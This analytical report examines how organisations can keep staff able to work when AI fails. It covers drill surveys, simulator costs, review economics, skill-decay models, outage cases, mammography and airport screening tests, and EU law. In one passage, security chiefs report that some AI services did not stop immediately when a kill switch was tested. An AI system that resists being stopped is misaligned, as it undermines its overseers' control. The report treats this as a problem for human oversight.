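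### Surveys of disaster recovery testing

Surveys cover many more organisations than incident reports, but in much less detail. The best known is *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019) by DORA, a research group owned by Google, which sells cloud computing. Of the almost 1,000 people who responded, mostly engineers and managers, only 40% said their organisation tested disaster recovery on live systems at least once a year, by switching to spare equipment or deliberately disrupting the service.

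DORA found that organisations that ran these tests were more likely to have high availability, meaning that their services worked when users needed them, but it didn't publish the size of the difference. It also found that organisations that acted on what they learned from exercises were 1.4 times as likely to be in the top group for software delivery. DORA based the groups on how quickly and reliably organisations released software and how fast they recovered from failures.

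The breakdown by type of test is less favourable to the most ambitious exercises.

| Type of test | Lowest group | Top group | All respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion exercise, with no real systems | 35% | 30% | 28% |
| Switching an application to a spare | 25% | 49% | 43% |
| Switching infrastructure, such as a data centre, to a spare | 27% | 38% | 38% |
| Disrupting a realistic test system | 18% | 29% | 23% |
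| Disrupting a live system | 18% | 13% | 12% |
| Automated, regular disruption of live systems | 9% | 9% | 8% |

The top group was about twice as likely as the lowest to practise switching applications, but slightly less likely to disrupt live systems. Weaker organisations may have started disrupting live systems because they had more outages, so this difference doesn't show that the practice is harmful. It also doesn't support the idea that the most realistic exercise is always the most useful.

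The link with availability is also weaker than it sounds. DORA's *Survey Questions* shows that respondents rated availability for the main service they worked on, but reported how often their whole organisation ran tests. Some of those tests may not have involved that service. The availability score also covered whether the team had clear targets and made improvements after missing them. A careful team would score well on these questions and probably run more tests too, so the two could be linked even if the tests had no effect.

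Two 2026 surveys suggest that testing is still infrequent. Forrester's *The State of Disaster Recovery Preparedness 2026*, produced with the Disaster Recovery Journal, had 74 respondents. Of the 33 who answered the failover question, 40% said their organisation switched at least some work to its alternate data centre and ran it there at least once a year. With so few answers, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to somewhat over half. Forrester also recruited some respondents from its own clients and the journal's members, and it says these groups know more about disaster recovery than average.

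SIOS Technology, which sells software for keeping systems available, carried out the other survey, of 250 IT leaders in North America and the UK. Techstrong IT reported that 7% of respondents tested their recovery arrangements monthly, a third tested them only once a year, and another 22% didn't know how often their organisation tested. SIOS benefits if customers worry about outages, but that doesn't obviously explain why so many respondents said they didn't know.

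None of these surveys measured how well staff could recover a system themselves, and a fully automatic failover would count as a test.

### Which outages become public

Companies choose which incidents to describe, which can bias the evidence in either direction. Cloudflare's second power failure and Meta's scheduler incident were partly success stories, which companies have good reason to publish. But AWS promises a public summary only when an event affects customers broadly and significantly. If a well-drilled AWS team fixes a fault in five minutes, outsiders may never hear about it. We therefore can't determine how often exercises work by counting successes and failures in public reports.

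Comparing companies doesn't show whether drills help, because well-run companies probably both drill more and fail less. They can afford spare equipment and experienced engineers, and they have time to fix the problems an exercise reveals. Many companies also start drilling after an unusually bad outage, and their next one would probably be milder even without drills, because extreme outages are rare. That is less of a concern for Cloudflare's two power failures, since the same site lost all its power both times, but the company had rebuilt much of its software in between.

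In a fair test, a company would choose at random which of several similar teams started drills first, then compare the teams. Neither the incident reports nor the surveys include such a comparison. The company would need to measure recovery from ordinary incidents, because major outages are too rare. It should also apply any repair prompted by a drill to every team's systems. Otherwise the drilled teams might recover faster just because their systems had been repaired.

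## What do exercises cost compared with live review?

Exercises can cost far less than live review if a few hours of them maintain as much skill as many hours of reviewing. Nobody has measured whether they do, so anyone comparing the two has to assume how much exercise time replaces an hour of review. The costs themselves are easier to estimate, especially in aviation, where the US regulator publishes a cost analysis when it adds to pilots' required training.

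### Simulators and the people in them

The most detailed figures concern the FAA's *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers* (2013), the rule that made US airline pilots practise full stalls, upsets and bounced landings in a full flight simulator. In its cost analysis, the FAA (2013) estimated that the new exercises would add 30 to 45 minutes to recurrent training. It assumed that a simulator costs $500 an hour, excluding the instructor, so the extra exercises use $250 to $375 of simulator time. The hourly fee covers buying, maintaining and reprogramming the simulator.

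AVweb's *FAA Issues Final Pilot Training Rule* reported that the FAA put the rule's cost at up to $354 million and its benefits at $689 million over the ten years from 2019, in 2012 dollars.

Simulator rental seems to make up less than a third of the rule's cost. The FAA also estimated the total at higher rental rates: $323.1 million at $550 an hour and $332.4 million at $600. The extra $50 an hour adds $9.3 million, which implies about 186,000 simulator hours. At $500 an hour, those hours cost $93 million out of a total of about $314 million. Most of the rest presumably pays for pilots' and instructors' time, so an organisation with a free simulator would still pay most of the cost.

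Airlines thought the agency's cost estimate was too low. The agency had timed the exercises by watching two of its own pilots in an Airbus A330 simulator. It also priced simulator time by the hour, although several airlines said the industry standard was a four-hour block. An airline that couldn't fit another 45 minutes into an existing session might have to pay $2,000 for a new block instead of $375. The agency replied that airlines had five years to renegotiate their contracts. It also left out flights and hotels because it assumed pilots wouldn't need an extra day, but it found that the benefits would exceed the costs even if they did.

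The benefits are less certain than the costs. The agency identified 11 accidents between 1988 and 2009 that the training might have prevented or made less severe, and estimated how much it would have helped in each case. These estimates are expert judgements, and nobody has measured the training's effect on later accidents.

Simulators also need upgrades when the exercises change. The FAA's *Flight Simulation Training Device Qualification Standards for Extended Envelope and Adverse Weather* (2016) estimated that preparing existing simulators for the new exercises would cost $72.7 million. The FAA expected rental income to repay the owners in full, so adding this sum to the cost of the training rule would count it twice. Owners could save money by upgrading only the simulators they would use for these exercises.

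The FAA proposed requiring new simulators to have a 200-degree field of view, up from 180. An airline trade association said this would add 20 to 30% to the cost of the visual system. The FAA dropped the proposal because there was little evidence that it would make flying safer. That was sensible, because experienced pilots seem to gain little from some other expensive features, such as motion.

In a nuclear plant, the main cost is having enough people to run the reactor while others train. Someone has to fill each control-room position for 8,760 hours a year. If an operator works 1,800 hours a year, each position needs about 4.9 people. Reactor operators averaged 193 hours of continuing training a year in the survey cited by the IAEA, which would leave 1,607 hours for shifts and raise the number of people per position to about 5.5. A control room with five positions would need about three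 more operators to cover the training. In practice, plants commonly employ a whole extra crew so one crew can train together while the others cover the shifts.

### Engineers' time and accidental outages

Software exercises need little special equipment, so most of their cost is staff time. If eight engineers play Google's Wheel of Misfortune for an hour every week, they spend 416 hours a year on it, or about $25,000 at $60 an hour. One two-hour drill for 200 people costs almost as much.

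Exercises on live systems can also cause the failures they are meant to prepare for. Google once looked for hidden dependencies by blocking access to one test database out of about a hundred. Within minutes, staff and customers lost access to important services. Engineers stopped the test, but their procedure for undoing it failed, and they needed about an hour to restore access another way. In the Facebook drain test that brought web traffic back too early, errors continued for more than five hours.

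An organisation can budget for the risk that an exercise causes an outage by multiplying the chance of an outage by its cost. If one exercise in 50 causes an outage that costs $500,000, each exercise has an expected cost of $10,000. This figure overstates the harm if the same fault would eventually have caused an outage anyway, perhaps at night with nobody ready to respond. Exercises on old cases or spare equipment avoid nearly all the risk, and they are enough for practising code review.

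### Staff hours, delay and worse decisions

The staff time needed for live review grows in proportion to the amount of work reviewed, and AI is increasing that amount. Singh and colleagues note that AI now generates about three-quarters of new code at Google, up from about half in late 2025, and that engineers approve it. Unless reviewers spend less time on each change, review hours will rise as AI produces work faster.

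Review also delays changes. If a team makes 50 changes a week and each waits four hours for a reviewer, the changes wait a total of 200 hours a week. The delay matters little when nobody needs a change yet, but a lot when the change repairs a fault that customers have noticed.

The least visible cost is that a reviewer can make a good decision worse. Singh and colleagues use a simple formula for how a worker affects the results while the AI is working:

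share correct = AI's share correct + influence × share of work routed through the worker × (worker's share correct − AI's share correct)

Suppose the AI gets 95% of decisions right and the worker gets 85% right alone. The firm routes 20% of decisions through the worker, whose influence on them is 0.5. The share of correct decisions falls to 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.2 × (0.85 − 0.95) = 0.94, which means 100 more mistakes per 10,000 decisions. With a worker who gets 97% right, the same arrangement would prevent 20 mistakes per 10,000.

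The formula is too pessimistic about some reviewers because it assumes they pull results towards their own average. Someone who is worse than the AI overall may still be good at noticing the particular mistakes it makes. But experiments support the concern. Singh and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people and AI together often did worse than the better of the two alone, especially when the AI was stronger. They also cite a study in which radiologists gave too little weight to the AI's predictions and did no better on average with them.

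### A worked comparison

Imagine a company with 50 reviewers who each work 160 hours a month and cost $60 an hour. They spend 20% of their time on live review:

50 × 160 × 0.20 = 1,600 hours a month

Now suppose that six hours of exercises a month would keep each reviewer equally skilled:

50 × 6 = 300 hours a month

The company saves 1,300 hours, or $78,000, a month before it pays for the exercises. All these numbers are invented, and the assumption that each reviewer needs six hours of exercises a month matters most. Each reviewer now spends 32 hours a month on live review, so an hour of exercises would have to do as much for their skill as 5.3 hours of reviewing. That could be realistic if reviewers rarely see a serious error in live work and a coach can show them ten in an afternoon. It is less likely if they learn a lot from ordinary changes.

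The company also misses the errors that live reviewers would have caught. The table shows the monthly saving for different amounts of exercise and different values of catching those errors.

| Exercise hours needed per person | Errors worth $0 | Errors worth $30,000 | Errors worth $60,000 | Errors worth $90,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | $78,000 | $48,000 | $18,000 | –$12,000 |
| 12 | $60,000 | $30,000 | $0 | –$30,000 |
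| 20 | $36,000 | $6,000 | –$24,000 | –$54,000 |
| 32 | $0 | –$30,000 | –$60,000 | –$90,000 |

Each extra hour of exercises per person costs $3,000 a month, so if live review catches few errors, the company can underestimate the hours needed by a fair amount and still save money. The value of the errors caught matters more. If reviewers catch 12 errors a month that would each have cost $5,000, live review is worth $60,000 a month, and replacing it with 12 hours of exercises per person would only break even. The company should also subtract the cost of good decisions that reviewers wrongly overturn. If they overturn four a month, at $5,000 each, the value of live review falls to $40,000.

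Running the exercises would reduce the saving from $78,000 to $64,800. One engineer working full time on choosing old changes and checking the answers would cost $9,600 a month. One coach for every five reviewers would add 60 hours, or $3,600.

Code review is a good candidate for exercises partly because reviewers can practice on an ordinary computer. If they needed the kind of simulator pilots use, at $500 an hour with two people in each session, the 300 hours of practice would cost $75,000 and leave a saving of only $3,000.

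The company could combine exercises with some live review. Suppose the errors would cost $60,000, and reviewers could prevent half of that loss by spending 5% of their time on the riskiest changes. With six hours of exercises as well, the company would use 700 hours of staff time instead of 1,600, saving $54,000. The errors it missed would cost $30,000, leaving it $24,000 better off, compared with $18,000 if it stopped live review completely.

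### How a better checker weakens the case for practice

The comparison above assumes that the company wants to keep its reviewers equally skilled. In Gan and Gan's model, a better checker gives the company less reason to do so, even if the company bears all the harm from errors.

With a strong checker, staff add little on an ordinary day. By the model's formula, one more unit of skill in the simulated organisation with the best checker would raise error detection by only about 0.2 percentage points while the checker was working, but by nearly 16 points once it failed. The organisation has to pay for the skill all the time but gets most of the benefit during interruptions.

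The table shows what three organisations choose after a long period without interruptions, and how well they then cope with one. All the figures are simulated.

| | Weak checker | Medium checker | Strong checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of routine work kept for practice | 100% | 31% | 0% |
| Errors detected while the checker works | 86.8% | 91.1% | 99.3% |
| Errors detected when it first fails | 75.0% | 50.0% | 21.5% |
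| After 1 period | 75.6% | 56.7% | 36.2% |
| After 5 periods | 77.1% | 69.7% | 62.6% |
| After 10 periods | 77.8% | 74.6% | 71.5% |

Over a long run of normal and interrupted periods, the organisation with the strong checker still misses fewer errors: 8.8%, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weak checker. But during interruptions it misses more, 41.3% compared with 23.0%. That higher rate may be acceptable if errors are easy to correct afterwards, but not if a single one could be disastrous.

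When interruptions are long, the organisation has less reason to train while the checker is working and more reason to start late, once an interruption has begun, even if average uptime is unchanged. Suppose the checker is unavailable 20% of the time, in many short interruptions that don't help predict what happens next. The first unit of skill is then worth 2.46 in the model's units of cost, whether or not the checker is working today. If the checker is still unavailable 20% of the time but each interruption lasts about eight periods on average, that unit is worth 4.38 during an interruption and only 1.98 beforehand.

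### The price of a reserve

A company that wants a guaranteed level of skill also needs a reserve to last until new training helps. The general formula from Gan and Gan is:

starting skill = required skill / (share of skill kept each period)^(periods until training helps − 1)

In their earlier example, with a 10% loss per period and a four-period wait, staff had to start at about 1.372 times the required skill.

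In the model, the level of skill that steady practice can sustain is proportional to the amount of practice. If that were true of the 50 reviewers, and six hours a month kept them exactly at the required level, the reserve would take about 8.2 hours a month. The extra time would cost about $6,700 a month, a small part of the $78,000 saving. If training took eight periods to help, the reserve would take 12.5 hours and the extra cost would be about $19,600. The company could reduce the reserve if trained people were already due to arrive during the interruption, or if reviewing without the checker quickly restored everyone's skill.

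Gan and Gan simulate the cost of requiring an organisation to always have enough skill to detect at least half of the errors without the checker. With the weak and medium checkers, the requirement adds nothing, because the organisation already meets it when it minimises its costs. With the strong checker, the requirement raises the cost per period from 0.701 to 0.807, or about 15%. Even with this extra spending on practice, the organisation pays about a third less than the 1.203 it would pay with the medium checker.

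An organisation can also detect more errors during an interruption by accepting more false alarms. In the simulation, the organisation with the strong checker normally allows reviewers to reject 5% of sound work. If it allows 20%, it immediately detects 50.6% of errors instead of 21.5%, without extra practice. A company might tolerate rejecting that much sound work for a day or two, but probably not for a month.

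Companies have even less reason to maintain skill when customers or the public suffer most of the harm. With the medium checker, an organisation that bears only 30% of the harm detects 23% of errors when the checker first fails, instead of 50%. Insurers could provide some of the missing incentive, because they can inspect training logs and drills. Bauer (2026) models this in *Insuring the Fallback* and finds that insurance reduces the return on keeping skill, but audits can remove part of this effect.

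### Which workers would a firm keep in practice?

Singh and colleagues also use their model to ask who should get live practice among workers who perform worse than the AI.

If workers can't leave, the firm gives the most practice to the least skilled. They have the most to learn, so each unit of practice adds more skill, and the firm can raise their skill without paying the high wages of its best staff. It trains them only until they are good enough for an emergency. As failures become less likely, the firm gives everyone less practice. A more accurate AI doesn't change the amount of practice if it fails just as often, because the firm needs the workers' skill only when the AI isn't working.

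This can reverse when workers can move to a rival. In the main version of the model, both firms pay the same, so workers prefer the job that will teach them more. The firm then has a reason to offer practice to the most skilled of its workers who are still below the AI's level, because it loses less output when they practise and their extra skill is worth more in the job market. But it may also lose the people it has trained. In one example, one firm gives workers full practice and the other gives none. The firm that gives none earns more per worker, 7.732 compared with 7.465, because it can later hire people its rival has trained.

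The model is a poor guide to keeping experts in practice, because it assumes that anyone at or above the AI's level keeps their skill without practice. The pilots with few recent landings flew less accurately, which suggests that skilled people need practice too. A firm that trained only its weakest reviewers might also have nobody left who could handle the hardest cases.

The model also shows how expensive live practice can become as AI gets more reliable. Workers in it learn partly by dealing with failures, so they learn less when failures are rare. The share of work that must pass through people just to keep their skill steady is:

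share of work = rate of loss / (rate of learning × chance of failure + rate of loss)

In one example from Singh and colleagues, the rate of loss is 0.3, the rate of learning is 0.5 and the AI fails 45% of the time. Workers have to take part in 57% of the work. If the AI failed only 5% of the time, they would have to take part in 92%. These rates are invented, and no company would use an AI that failed 45% of the time for serious work. But if people learn mainly from failures, exercises have a clear advantage, because an instructor can create failures without waiting for the AI to fail.

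Neither model shows whether exercises or live work maintain skill more cheaply. Singh and colleagues combine review, hands-on work and taking over difficult cases into a single measure of engagement, and don't include exercises as a separate option. Gan and Gan separate live practice from training, but they assume that training is much cheaper at first. In their simulation, the first unit of skill costs 0.15 through training and 1 through live practice. Training becomes more expensive as the organisation does more of it, and live practice is worthwhile only after the cheap training runs out. The organisation with the strong checker drops all its live practice because of this assumption, so the result isn't evidence that exercises are better value.

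A company could use its own records to estimate how much skill practice and training each add. Gan and Gan suggest testing people repeatedly without the checker, recording how much practice and training they did between tests, and running a regression on the results. The records should separate live review done with the checker running from unaided work.

The tests would have to be fairly large. Even with 100 faulty cases and 100 sound ones, one person's score would be too imprecise to show the loss expected over a single period, so the company would need to combine results from many people. At five minutes a case, the 200 cases would take each reviewer almost 17 hours, or nearly three months of the exercises in the worked example. It would therefore make sense to use the exercises themselves as the test, with new cases each time.

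## Can staff who work with AI rehearse doing without it?

Staff can rehearse working without AI, but few organisations seem to have tested how well their people would manage. Some software teams have tried days without AI, and hospitals run drills for computer outages. Breast screening and airport security offer better models for work that depends on judgement, because both test people on cases with known answers.

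### Absent, wrong or withdrawn

An AI service can become unreachable even when nothing is wrong with the AI. On 18 November 2025, a network failure at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for about 20% of the world's websites, left many people unable to reach chatbots that relied on it. SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025) reported that the failure lasted about five and a half hours and affected ChatGPT, the video generator Sora and apparently Claude. A company that used ChatGPT and kept Claude as a backup could have lost both.

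The overlapping outages of September 2026 raised the same problem. Walker noted that people were also reporting trouble with Google's Gemini, though Google hadn't confirmed an outage. Other outages are shorter and affect one supplier. Anthropic's *Claude.ai unavailable and elevated errors on the API* (2026) records one on 28 April that lasted 78 minutes and also disrupted logins to Claude Code, the company's programming tool.

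AI can also keep running and give wrong answers, as happened to some customers during the same Cloudflare failure. Prince explained that websites on the newer version of Cloudflare's software showed error pages, so their owners could see that something had broken. Websites on the older version showed no errors, but the machine-learning model used to detect bots gave every visitor a score of zero, so sites that used the score to block bots would have turned away many real people.

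A slower decline is harder to notice. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reported that Anthropic explained the problem after weeks of user complaints. A team relying on Claude Code that month had no clear moment to start checking its work more carefully.

A supplier may have to withdraw a model for weeks. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to block foreign nationals from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company announced the same day that it was removing both models for everyone (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

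This was a mild case because Anthropic had released the models only three days before the order, so hardly anyone could have lost skill by relying on them, and its other models stayed available. Losing a model that a company had built its work around for two years would be much harder. Fable 5 also came back slightly changed, with a new safety filter that blocked harmless programming requests more often and passed them to an older model, so teams had a reason to check their usual work again before relying on it.

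An exercise has to reproduce the particular failure, because each one demands something different from staff.

| Failure | What the organisers do | What staff practise | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI is absent for hours | Switch it off on a day staff don't know in advance | Deciding what can wait and doing urgent cases unaided | Time taken and errors on urgent cases |
| The AI is wrong without warning | Leave it on and plant wrong answers | Noticing the problem and ceasing to rely on the AI | Wrong answers accepted, and time until someone raises the alarm |
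| The AI is withdrawn for weeks | Take it away from one team for several days | Sharing out the work and keeping up the standard | Backlog, and whether errors rise as people tire |

Practice without AI may not prepare people for AI that is wrong. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which medical students diagnosed less accurately with misleading AI explanations than with no explanation, and their confidence no longer matched how often they were right. Switching off a faulty AI could therefore make the task easier, but a team that practises only with the AI off gets no practice in deciding when to do that.

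Organisations also don't have to rely only on people to notice when the AI is getting worse. Gan and Gan suggest regularly testing the AI by itself on new cases taken from current work. If its score falls, the organisation can learn that the AI has lost accuracy, perhaps because the work has changed, before anyone declares an outage.

### Exercises that have taken place

Atlassian, a software company, has run one of the few documented exercises in working without AI. About 120 people used AI as much as possible for one day and avoided it the next. According to Atlassian's *AI Play/Pause Days*, more than 80% felt an urge to ask the AI on the day without it, and nearly a quarter reached for it without thinking. Afterwards, 92% felt more confident about when not to use it.

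These results show how habitual AI use had become, but they don't show how well staff could work without it, because Atlassian reported how people felt about the two days and not how good their work was. Its instructions also let people use AI if avoiding it would block necessary work. That is reasonable on an ordinary working day, but the exempted tasks may be the ones a team most needs to practise. A team could practise those tasks without AI on copies of finished work, where a delay or mistake wouldn't matter.

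Hospitals have more experience rehearsing computer failures. UHN, a Toronto hospital network, changed its emergency procedures after a faulty network switch caused an outage in January 2023. It says it then tested the changes by talking nearly 50 leaders through an invented outage. Radiologists have gone further, with drills for losing the system that stores and displays scans. *PACS downtime drill*, by Dhamija, Moskovitz and colleagues, describes one that tested a department's workflow.

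Real outages can last much longer than a drill. DOTmed's *‘Not if, but when’* describes a hospital that spent 24 days without electronic health records and took 39 days to fully restore its radiology systems. Staff typed reports in Microsoft Word and kept in touch by WhatsApp and Zoom. For 21 days they read scans on software that nobody had intended as a backup, and each scan took significantly longer to interpret.

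The radiologists in that hospital had lost their tools but presumably not their skill, since they read scans every day. If a department lost its AI system instead, the scans would load normally, but doctors who had spent years approving the AI's findings might struggle to read them alone. A conventional downtime drill wouldn't reveal this, because it tests whether work can move through the department and doesn't check whether the diagnoses are right.

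### Exercises that people recommend

Most of the more demanding ideas are still only recommendations. ECRI, a US patient-safety organisation, recommends in *When healthcare systems go dark* that hospitals rehearse long outages and partial failures instead of assuming an ideal recovery. That advice fits the 39-day recovery, but a hospital can't stop using its records for a month to practise. It could instead start an exercise at a simulated day ten, with a backlog and some regular staff absent.

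*How AI is Reshaping Enterprise Resiliency* (Leach, 2026) proposes one exercise that combines a silent AI failure, a problem at the supplier and a decision to stop the AI from acting on its own. Leach works for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, and wrote the article with contributions from Rubrik, which sells data-recovery products. Several security chiefs told Leach that when they tested their "kill switch", some AI services didn't stop immediately and had to be isolated in stages. Leach also argues that an organisation hasn't recovered until it has checked that the restored AI behaves properly.

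In August 2026 the web-development project htmx called for "No AI Fridays". Global Nerdy, a technology blog, quotes its argument that giving up AI for one day a week should be an easy trade if it makes people so productive. For a full-time employee, that is 32 hours a month, as much time as the reviewers in the earlier example spent on live review. A "No AI Friday" would give programmers plenty of practice at ordinary work, but nobody would choose difficult cases for them or tell them what they had missed.

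Industrial plants could set a target they might fail, such as having operators run a chemical unit for 72 hours without AI and show within 30 minutes of losing it that the unit is stable. Each plant would write down which signs of trouble require switching the AI off, and authorize the operator on shift to do it. When the AI returned, it would only give advice until people had compared its decisions with their own. Plants already have reason to prepare, since the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR have let an AI system control a distillation column for 35 days. But this kind of test remains a proposal, and the 72 hours and 30 minutes are round numbers not based on evidence.

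### Mammograms and false threat images

A library of past cases can serve as a simulator for judgement work. In the UK's breast screening programme, radiologists and other readers regularly interpret sets of difficult mammograms in a scheme called PERFORMS, then compare their results with their colleagues'. The organisers know the answers because biopsies confirm some cancers and later screening shows which women stayed healthy. The images are real, so readers face nearly the same visual task as at work.

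A test's conditions still affect its result. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%. People seem less willing to report something they rarely find, so a test with many cancers can overstate how well radiologists do in normal work.

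The difference doesn't always go that way. In *The "Laboratory" Effect* (Gur and colleagues, 2008), nine radiologists reread mammograms they had already interpreted in the clinic and did worse in the laboratory. In Australia, Soh and colleagues concluded in *Screening Mammography* (2013) that test sets described actual reporting reasonably well. Test scores may therefore help an organisation decide who needs practice, but they are a poor estimate of how many errors people will miss on a working day.

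Planting cases in live work avoids part of this problem. At many airports, threat image projection software inserts false images of weapons or bombs into the X-ray pictures of passengers' bags. The screener gets a message after finding or missing one. If the screener raises the alarm when there is no false image, the software displays a message saying so, and staff treat the bag as a possible real threat.

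In *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (2005), Hofer and Schwaninger studied how well the results measure each screener's ability. They recommended combining many results and using a large, representative library of threats. They also recommended allowing for how hard each image is, since a gun is easier to recognise from the side than end-on. Otherwise, a screener who happened to get easy images could look better than a more skilled colleague.

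Even a careful score can't show how many real weapons get through, because nobody knows how many passengers carry them. Covert testers who bring prohibited items through the checkpoint provide a separate measure. The false images also make threats more common, which may keep screeners more willing to report them. That is a benefit while the images continue, but the score wouldn't predict how screeners would do if the images stopped.

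### Building and scoring a case library

A company could copy both methods for its code reviewers, teaching them with old changes and planting errors in the live queue to see whether the teaching worked. However, a library of old faults can contain only those that somebody eventually found. Planted errors can add some of the missing kinds, but only those the organisers can imagine.

The score has to count false alarms as well as misses. Gan and Gan recommend a standard measure from signal detection theory:

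sensitivity = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of sound cases rejected)

A reviewer's sensitivity is z(share of errors caught) − z(share of sound changes rejected), where z converts a percentage into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. Suppose one reviewer catches 90% of errors but rejects 30% of sound changes, for a sensitivity of 1.28 − (−0.52), or about 1.8. Another catches 80% and rejects only 5%, which gives 0.84 − (−1.64), or about 2.5. The second reviewer catches fewer errors but is better at telling good changes from bad ones. The first may catch more errors just because they are more willing to reject changes.

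The formula also helps with the mammography problem. If people miss more cancers at work only because they have become more reluctant to report them, they will also raise fewer false alarms, and their sensitivity will stay about the same. If their sensitivity falls too, they are having a harder time seeing the cancers.

Adding sound cases makes the test's measure of sensitivity more precise. In Gan and Gan's example, the standard error is about 0.25 with 100 faulty cases and 100 sound ones, and falls to 0.16 when the number of sound cases rises to 400. The extra cases also bring the mix closer to real work, but the test takes two and a half times as long, so an organisation might spread it over several months.

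### What differs from a cockpit

The right answer to an office case can change overnight, whereas an engine failure on a particular aircraft stays much the same for decades. If a bank tightens its lending rules in March, a loan that was correct to approve in January may now be wrong, and an exercise that still rewards staff for approving it is negative training. Somebody has to review the exercise library whenever a rule, product or type of fraud changes. Nuclear plants had the same problem when a simulator no longer matched the reactor, though an office may change its rules far more often than a plant modifies its reactor.

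The correct answer may also be disputed. Software tests can prove that a line of code fails, and a biopsy can confirm cancer. But a bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the customer would have repaid it, and two experienced editors may disagree about whether a post breaks the rules. Gan and Gan want independent experts to settle the answer before anyone takes the test. If the experts can't agree, the organisers should leave the case out of the score and use it for discussion. The scored cases will be clearer than those in real work, so people will probably do somewhat better on the test than they would on the job.

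Some staff may never have done the job without AI. Pilots learn to fly by hand before an airline hires them, but a new claims handler may use AI from the first day. Tsim and colleagues distinguish losing a skill from never learning it, which they call "never-skilling". They cite a survey in which 85.5% of medical trainees already used AI tools for purposes such as clinical decisions and research, while 97.1% had no formal teaching about AI. People who never learned the work need a proper course first, not just a short monthly exercise, and the quick relearning that rusty pilots showed may not apply to them.

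The greatest difference is volume. An airliner needs about the same number of pilots whether the autopilot works or not, but AI may do far more work than the available staff could take over. Imagine an insurer whose AI assesses 5,000 claims a day. The insurer has 40 trained people who can each assess 28 claims a day unaided:

40 × 28 = 1,120 claims a day, or about 22% of the work

The other 3,880 claims would join the backlog each day. Anthropic's models were unavailable for about 12 working days, and an outage that long would leave 46,560 claims waiting. Even if practice doubled everyone's speed, staff would handle only 45% of the work, so exercises can't make up for a shortage of people.

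The insurer should therefore practise choosing which claims to assess. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) recommends stricter controls on AI tasks whose effects can't be undone, and the same principle could guide people who have to take over. Staff might first assess claims for urgent surgery, then those where a delay would cause lasting hardship, and leave small refunds until the AI returns. The exercise would need to give staff several hundred claims and too little time to finish them, because 20 neatly chosen cases wouldn't teach them to make these choices.

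The exercise also has to include everyone whose decision the work depends on. Gan and Gan give the example of ICLR, a major AI conference, where submissions rose by 59.8% between 2024 and 2025 and the number of reviewers more than doubled. But the number of area chairs, who weigh up the reviews and help decide, rose by only 31.9%, so each had more papers to handle. Similarly, an insurer could train plenty of claims assessors and still have too few people able to settle their disagreements.

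### Errors and cases that exercises leave alone

An organisation that stops live review needs another way to catch current errors, unless it can accept them. Supporters of exercises can argue that people aren't necessarily the best at catching them. Software can test every code change in minutes, a company can release changes to a few customers first, and a second AI can check every decision without getting tired.

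A second AI helps more if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two systems each miss 5% of errors and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 0.25%, or one error in 400. But if they learned from similar data and both miss the same 4%, the second system catches only a fifth of the errors the first missed. Gan and Gan warn that people can also miss the same errors as an AI, for instance when both rely on the same incorrect reference document. The organisation can measure this overlap by giving all its checkers the same planted errors and counting those that every checker misses.

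Experts can also check a random sample of the AI's decisions. If they examine 300 and find no errors, the organisation can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 1% (3 divided by 300). At 15 minutes per decision, this takes 75 hours. Sampling is a good way to notice that the AI is getting worse, but it will rarely catch a particular serious mistake. If the experts decide each case before seeing the AI's answer, they also practise working without AI on current cases.

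Knowledge of current cases is harder to replace with software. If the AI keeps the notes and decides what is urgent, staff may lose both when it fails, or the fault may be in the notes or priorities themselves. Hospitals commonly keep a read-only copy of patient records for use in an outage. A claims department could likewise save, outside the AI system, a daily list of open cases, their deadlines and any promises to customers. It could then start each exercise from the previous day's list. Staff would learn how long it takes to work out where each case stands, which they can't learn from old cases with tidy files.

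### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires capable people to oversee high-risk AI, but it doesn't explicitly require them to rehearse working without the AI. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and some medical devices. Article 14 mainly covers how these systems are designed. A system must let its overseers understand its limits, notice when it behaves oddly, reject its answers and stop it. It must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily.

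Article 26 requires organisations that use the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Gan and Gan point out that the Act doesn't specify how those people should stay competent when AI does the routine work, or how to test whether they could do that work when the AI is unavailable. An employee could have full authority to stop a hiring system but be unable to assess the applicants afterwards.

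A regulator could reasonably argue that "necessary" competence includes enough recent practice to recognise a bad answer. That argument would support regular tests with planted errors. It is a weaker argument for requiring outage exercises, because overseeing an AI system is a different job from doing its work without it.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, comes closer to requiring rehearsal. Under Article 11, firms must test their continuity and recovery plans for computer systems at least once a year, and most must include switching to backup systems in those tests. Under Article 28, a firm that relies on an outside technology supplier for a critical or important function must have a sufficiently tested plan for leaving that supplier. A bank that rents an AI model to decide on loans would probably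 have to test both kinds of plan.

However, the law is about keeping the service going, and relying on staff is only one way to do that. A bank could comply by switching to a second AI supplier, and no loan officer would have to decide a case without AI. But if its plan says that loan officers will take over, the annual test ought to have them decide realistic cases, in the numbers the plan assumes. A meeting at which managers agree that the officers could do this would test very little.
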